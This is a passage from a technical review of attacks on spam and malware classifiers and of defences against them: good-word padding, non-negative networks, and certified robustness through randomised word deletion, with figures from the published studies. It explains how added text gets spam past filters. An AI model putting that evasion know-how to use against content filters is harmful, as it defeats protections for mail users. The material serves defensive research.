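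Random filler simulates an adversary who knows nothing about the filter. In Lowd and Meek's experiment, a tester who used only random dictionary words would have concluded that added words did no harm, but 29 well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes. It is therefore useful to plot separate curves for random words, words guessed from public text, words chosen with feedback, and words chosen with full knowledge of the weights. For a neural network, even the last curve may overstate the filter's robustness, because the tester's search may miss the most damaging words.

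Tests of a defence should also include an adversary who knows about it. Otherwise the defence may appear to work only because the test attack is badly suited to it. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, found this problem with a compression-based filter that had seemed fairly resistant to good words. Its software cut each message off at 2,500 bytes, which could remove the added words because the researchers had put them at the end. When they raised the limit to 10,000 bytes, recall with 500 added words fell to 62.7%. An adversary who knew about the original limit could have put the words first.

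### Scoring the parts of an email separately

The main defence that Jorgensen and colleagues tested uses the multiple-instance assumption, under which an email is spam if at least one of its parts is. They split each email into parts and trained a version of logistic regression that gives each part its own probability of being spam, pⱼ. The probability for the whole email is then

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

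A part full of good words can't cancel the evidence in another part. If one part has a 95% probability of being spam and the other has 2%, the email as a whole has a 95.1% probability.

The researchers tried several ways of splitting each email. The simplest cut it in half. Another sorted its words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail and those that were neutral, and treated each group as a part. The researchers divided 36,674 emails into 11 periods, trained each filter on one period and tested it on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in each test set and adjusted the thresholds to keep precision at 90%.

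| Filter | Recall, no words added | Recall, 500 words added to half the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Email cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Words sorted into three groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |

The last column understates the attack's effect because only half the spam contained added words. Assuming each filter still caught the unaltered spam at its original rate, naive Bayes caught only about 2% of the altered messages, ordinary logistic regression about 15%, the filter that cut emails in half about 37%, and the filter that sorted words about 89%.

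Cutting emails in half works when the spammer puts all the good words at one end and doesn't add too many. If the added text is long enough, it extends into the half with the advertisement. Jorgensen and colleagues also tested a spammer who knows how the filter splits messages and spreads the good words throughout the email. With the same 500 words, recall fell from 67.3% to 50.6%.

Sorting words avoids this weakness because a word's position doesn't matter. Added good words go into the legitimate group and leave the spam group unchanged. When the researchers kept only the spam group, added words had no effect, but recall never exceeded 75.7%, even without an attack. Ignoring signs of legitimacy, as non-negative networks do by design, evidently makes a filter worse at classifying ordinary mail.

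Retraining the filters on spam that contained good words was also an effective defense. When the researchers added 10 good words to half of the training spam, ordinary logistic regression's recall under the 500-word attack rose from 56.7% to about 75%. The word-sorting filter's recall fell to about 88%, which was still the highest. When they added 30 or more, putting good words in the test spam began to make the filters more likely to catch it, as in the worked example where a good word's score became positive. However, the good words in the training and test messages came from the same list, and spam with words from a new list would have been harder to catch.

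Finally, Jorgensen and colleagues assumed an adversary who knew the training set and the 500 words that the filters used as features. This adversary added every good word among the 500 to every spam message. Recall fell below 6% for the three ordinary filters. The word-sorting filter still caught 74.3% of the spam, but its precision was 77.2%, so nearly a quarter of the messages it flagged were legitimate. The researchers considered every filter defeated for practical purposes. They did not test disguising spam words, which would remove evidence from the one group that added words can't affect.

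## Building in limits on what added text can do

A builder can design a filter so that added text has a provably limited effect, whichever words an adversary chooses, instead of testing the filter against stronger and stronger adversaries. Existing proofs each cover only certain changes, and stronger guarantees usually reduce accuracy on ordinary text.

### Weights that can't go below zero

Good-word attacks work only if some words have negative weights. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained spam and malware filters whose weights could not fall below zero.

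In a linear word-count filter, each word adds its weight times its count, wᵢxᵢ, to the score. Adding text never lowers a count, so if no weight is negative, it can't lower the score.

The argument extends to a network with several layers. Each unit in the first layer computes

h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here f is an activation function whose output never falls when its input rises, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the counts rise, the sum inside the brackets can't fall, so h can't fall either. The next layer takes these values of h as its inputs, and the same reasoning applies to every layer up to the final score. Such a classifier is called monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers its score.

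The constant b can still be negative, and in the linear filter it has to be, or the filter would flag every message. During training, the software resets any negative weight to zero after each step of gradient descent, so words typical of legitimate mail end up with zero weight. These words help set b during training but don't affect the score of a new message.

Every layer needs the constraint. If the first layer had negative weights, an added word could lower h, and the later layers would pass the drop on. Fleshman and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that constraining the last layer is enough, though their software constrains every layer. The filter also needs a single output score. If it computes one score for spam and another for legitimate mail and picks the higher, added words can raise the legitimate score above the spam score.

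### What breaks the proof

If a classifier averages word scores, added text can lower a message's score even when no weight is negative. As in the newsletter example, words that score zero still lower the average, so the message can get through. This happens because averaging uses each word's share of the text rather than its count, and each added word lowers the share of all the others.

Several common components cause the same problem. Softmax attention takes weight from existing tokens when new ones are added, and layer normalisation, which most transformers use, rescales each token's numbers by their spread. Truncation lets added words push the evidence past the length limit. Even a threshold that rises with length breaks the guarantee, because a sender can raise it by adding filler.

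Fleshman and colleagues found a less obvious failure in MalConv, a malware detector that processes a file's raw bytes. MalConv computes features for each stretch of bytes, keeps the highest value of each feature, and combines these values into a score. Bytes added at the end create new stretches without changing the old ones, so the highest values can't fall. If the weights used to combine them are non-negative, the score should never fall either. Adding bytes got 95.4% of 1,000 malicious files past the original detector and 0.6% past the version with non-negative weights, where the expected figure was zero.

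The cause was padding, a special symbol the software used to fill each file up to 2.1 million bytes. Malicious files in the training set were smaller on average and had more padding, so the network learned to treat the symbol as slight evidence of malware. Added bytes replaced some of the padding and removed that evidence. Random bytes worked just as well. The researchers suggest representing the padding symbol by zeros. Designers of a spam filter would need to take similar care with anything that depends on the amount of empty space.

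### What the constraint costs

The researchers trained logistic regression filters on two public collections of email from 2006 and 2007. Each feature recorded whether one of the 10,000 most common words was present in an email.

| Filter | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Added words needed to get all spam through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 97.4% | 99.3% | 7 |
| 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 91.2% | 82.0% | No number is enough |
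| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 96.2% | 94.0% | No number is enough |

The adversary in this test knew every weight in the filter. No number of added words was enough to get a spam message past the constrained filter if the filter would have caught it without them. But the constrained filter for 2006 missed 18% of the spam even with no words added.

The constrained filter catches more spam than the ordinary one only if enough spam contains well-chosen words. If a share q of spam does, the ordinary 2006 filter catches 99.3% × (1 − q) of all spam, which is less than the constrained filter's 82.0% when q exceeds about 17%. For 2007, the break-even point is about 6%. However, if the test mail had the same proportion of spam as the full collections, the constrained filters wrongly flagged about 15% of legitimate mail in 2006 and 7% in 2007, which few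 email users would accept.

The design partly causes these false alarms, because harmless context can't lower a message's score. A real invoice may contain "urgent", "account" and "payment". An ordinary filter can offset these words with the supplier's name and the order number, but a non-negative filter can't give those a weight below zero. For the same reason, it can't use the surrounding report to offset a quoted threat.

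The score of a harmless text also rises as the text gets longer. Suppose b is −6 and one word in every 100 of ordinary prose has a weight of 0.5 because it is common in spam, such as "offer". A harmless text then reaches the threshold at 1,200 words. Recording only whether a word is present slows the rise, since repeated words count once, but doesn't stop it. If a monotone filter flags the first page of a document, it must also flag the whole document. Its false alarm rate on complete documents therefore can't be lower than on their first pages.

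Fleshman and colleagues propose keeping both filters and switching to the constrained one when there are signs of an attack. They did not test this on spam, and attackers would target the switch. An operator could instead flag any message that either filter flags. Messages that the constrained filter catches would then still be caught no matter what text the sender added, but the system would also produce the false alarms of both filters.

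The guarantee covers only added text. A spammer can still remove or disguise words with positive weights, as in the experiments where inserting characters into selected words did far more damage than adding a legitimate sentence.

### Voting over copies with words removed

Randomised deletion works with any classifier, including a transformer. The software makes many copies of a text and randomly deletes words from each copy, with the same probability for every word. The classifier labels every copy, and the text gets the most common label. This is a form of randomised smoothing, a family of methods that classify many randomly altered versions of an input and take a vote.

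Suppose the deletion rate is 90%, so each word has a 10% chance of staying, and the classifier labels 95% of the copies of an email "spam". The sender then inserts k words. The chance that a copy loses all of them is 0.9ᵏ. Copies that do lose them all are just like copies of the original email, so 95% of these are still labelled "spam". In the worst case, the classifier labels every other copy "legitimate". The share of votes for "spam" is therefore at least

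0.9ᵏ × 0.95

With six inserted words, this is 0.531 × 0.95 = 0.505, which is still a majority. With seven, it is 0.478 × 0.95 = 0.454, so the guarantee no longer holds. The proof holds whichever words the sender inserts and wherever they go.

The same inequality also applies to an email that has already arrived. Suppose only 5% of its copies are labeled "spam", and the sender may have inserted k words before sending it. If s is the share of "spam" votes that the original would have received, then 0.9ᵏ × s can't exceed 0.05. With 21 inserted words, s is at most 0.457, so the original would also have passed as legitimate. With 22, the limit rises above one half. Seven words may be enough to get a message that the filter would have flagged past it by a narrow vote, but getting 95% of the votes for "legitimate" takes at least 22. An operator could therefore send emails with narrow votes for a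 second check.

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) proved more general limits for an adversary who can insert, delete or replace words, counting each change as one edit. Replacing a word is the worst case because it both removes and adds evidence. With the same 95% vote, the guarantee covers five edits of any kind instead of six insertions.

The software can't try every possible deletion, so Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies with random deletions to choose the label and 4,000 more to estimate the votes. They then calculated the certified radius, the number of edits that provably can't change the label. Because the calculation relies on a sample, each guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

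### Why this is little protection against pages of filler

Deleting more words extends the guarantee but leaves less evidence. The table assumes that 95% of the copies of the original text get the right label.

| Deletion rate | Inserted words covered | Average words left of a 20-word fraud | Copies with no word of the fraud left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 12 | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 63 | 0.2 | 82% |

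The last column shows that a 95% vote is unrealistic when the fraud is the only evidence in an email. At a deletion rate of 99%, 82% of the copies contain nothing fraudulent. If the classifier correctly labels those copies as not fraudulent, their votes will outnumber the rest.

The gardening newsletter added 480 words to the mailbox fraud. If each word has a 90% chance of being deleted, the chance that a copy loses all 480 is about 1 in 10²². To guarantee the label against that many insertions, the software would have to keep only about one word in 750, and 97% of the copies would contain none of the fraud's words.

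Random deletion does not reduce dilution either, because on average it removes the same proportion of the fraud and of the newsletter. If 20 of 500 words are fraudulent, deleting 90% of the words leaves an average of 2 fraudulent words out of 50.

In the published results, the loss in accuracy varies with the task. Each cell gives the accuracy and, in brackets, the median number of edits the guarantee covers.

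| Texts and their average length | No deletion | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 38 words | 94.8% | 91.7% (3) | 87.8% (3) | 25.1% (0) |
| Film reviews, 231 words | 93.5% | 88.3% (2) | 85.6% (3) | 68.0% (6) |
| Spam, 228 words | 98.0% | 97.8% (6) | 97.8% (10) | 84.2% (25) |

With four news topics, guessing would be right 25% of the time. At that deletion rate, about two-thirds of the copies of a 38-word article are empty. Accuracy falls more for film reviews than for emails of about the same length, probably because a single word such as "not" can reverse a review. Spam in the SpamAssassin collection evidently contains signs of spam throughout the message, so the good results for spam don't apply to a long email with one fraudulent sentence.

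These guarantees are for the worst case, and the method can do better against real attacks. TextFooler, a program that replaces important words with similar ones, reduced the ordinary spam filter's accuracy to 36.2%, while the filter with 90% deletion still had 95.5%. Against two programs that can also insert words, the ordinary filter kept 92.1% and 94.8%, so deletion could add little. The researchers counted any attack still unfinished after ten minutes as a failure, which makes all the filters look somewhat stronger. All three programs make small changes, so these tests don't measure resistance to pages of filler.

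### Deleting more from longer texts

A long text can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and remain recognisable, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate with length. One version keeps about 23 words on average from any email of at least average length. Another version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group.

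This makes the proof harder, because inserting words also raises the deletion rate. Copies of the longer text that have lost all the inserted words tend to be shorter than copies of the original, so they may get different labels. The researchers therefore assume the least favourable labels consistent with the observed vote, then check every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to a given number of edits.

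On SpamAssassin, AdaptDel+ raised the average certified radius to 12.35 edits, compared with 5.03 for a fixed rate of 90%. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.9%. (The main results table labels these figures with the name of a different collection, but the accuracies match those given for SpamAssassin elsewhere in the paper.)

Much of this gain may come from deleting more words rather than from adapting to length. With a fixed deletion rate of 95%, the median radius was already 10 edits at 97.8% accuracy. The simpler adaptive version, with a minimum rate of 95%, had an average radius of 11.58 edits at 97.7% accuracy.

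The abstract of *AdaptDel* reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of different texts that the guarantee covers. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and more than 200 places to insert one, each extra edit multiplies that number by millions, so five or six more edits are enough to produce an increase of this size. The strongest guarantee described here for arbitrary insertions into spam at close to normal accuracy covers 12 edits, which one pasted sentence can exceed.

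Certifying a text takes 5,000 runs of the classifier, although each copy is short. On a data-centre graphics processor, this took about 1.9 seconds per email for AdaptDel+ and 3.3 seconds for the fixed rate.

### Text-CRS and the limits of its insertion guarantee

Text-CRS, the system that Zhang and colleagues presented in 2023, adds random noise to the numbers that represent the words instead of only deleting words. It treats a text as a list of vectors in fixed positions and limits changes to the vectors and to their order separately. Each kind of change has its own noise:

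| Change | Random noise | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | Synonyms at random, with closer ones more likely (a "staircase" distribution) | How far down the list of synonyms the replacements are, added over all words |
| Reordering words | Uniform shuffling within groups | The total distance that words move |
| Inserting words | Gaussian (bell-curve) noise on the vectors, plus uniform shuffling of the whole text | The change in the vectors and the total distance moved |
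| Deleting words | Blanking each word with a fixed probability, plus uniform shuffling of the whole text | The number of words blanked and the total distance moved |

Certified accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee. The next table gives it for the encoder BERT, at the lowest noise level unless stated otherwise. The three collections contain news articles, product reviews and film reviews.

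| Change | AG's News | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy, no guarantee | 93.7% | 94.4% | 91.5% |
| Synonyms | 92.8% | 93.6% | 89.6% |
| Reordering | 95.6% | 94.8% | 92.2% |
| Insertion | 93.6% | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| Insertion, highest noise | 91.2% | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| Deletion | 94.6% | 93.8% | 91.4% |

The certified figures come from samples of 500 texts, so a difference of a point or two from ordinary accuracy may be chance. The figures also leave out the radius, which is how large a change each guarantee covers. Certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows, and covering larger changes requires more noise.

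Huang and colleagues argue in an appendix to *CERT-ED* that Text-CRS can't guarantee the label against even one arbitrary inserted word in any text with more than two positions. In a text that fills 100 positions, inserting a word at the start moves 99 words by one place each. Because Text-CRS keeps the length fixed, it treats the last word as moving 99 places to the front, where the new word replaces it. The moves add up to 198 places, but the guarantee can cover at most 100, even when every noisy copy gets the same label.

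An insertion near the end moves fewer words and can stay within this limit. It must also stay within the limit on the vectors, which is smaller than the greatest distance between two words. Text-CRS therefore covers some insertions, but its guarantee doesn't extend to an adversary who can choose any word and any position. Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

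Text-CRS may still help against weaker attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested it on texts in which a program had inserted synonyms of words already present and so misled ordinary classifiers. Text-CRS averaged 79.3% certified accuracy across three collections and two types of network. A method designed only for synonym replacement labelled 71.8% of the texts correctly, without a guarantee. The program had chosen its insertions to mislead the ordinary classifiers, so an adversary who targeted Text-CRS directly might do better.

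### What each method guarantees

| Method | Guarantee | Changes covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights on word counts or word presence | The score never falls, however much text someone adds | Added words only | Accuracy on email fell from 96.5% to 82.6% (2006) and from 99.7% to 93.6% (2007); harmless context can't clear a text; one run per text |
| Random deletion at a fixed 90% | The label survives a median of 6 edits on SpamAssassin | Any insertions, deletions and replacements of words | Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8%, but short decisive passages may disappear; 5,000 runs per text |
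| AdaptDel+ | The label survives an average of 12.35 edits on SpamAssassin | Any insertions, deletions and replacements of words | Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 96.9%; 5,000 runs per text, plus about 8 hours of calibration |
| Text-CRS for insertion | The label survives changes within the limits on vectors and positions | Some insertions, but not an arbitrary word at an arbitrary place | Certified accuracy of 90.8% on film reviews at the lowest noise and 84.0% at the highest, against 91.5% ordinary accuracy; about 100,000 runs per text |
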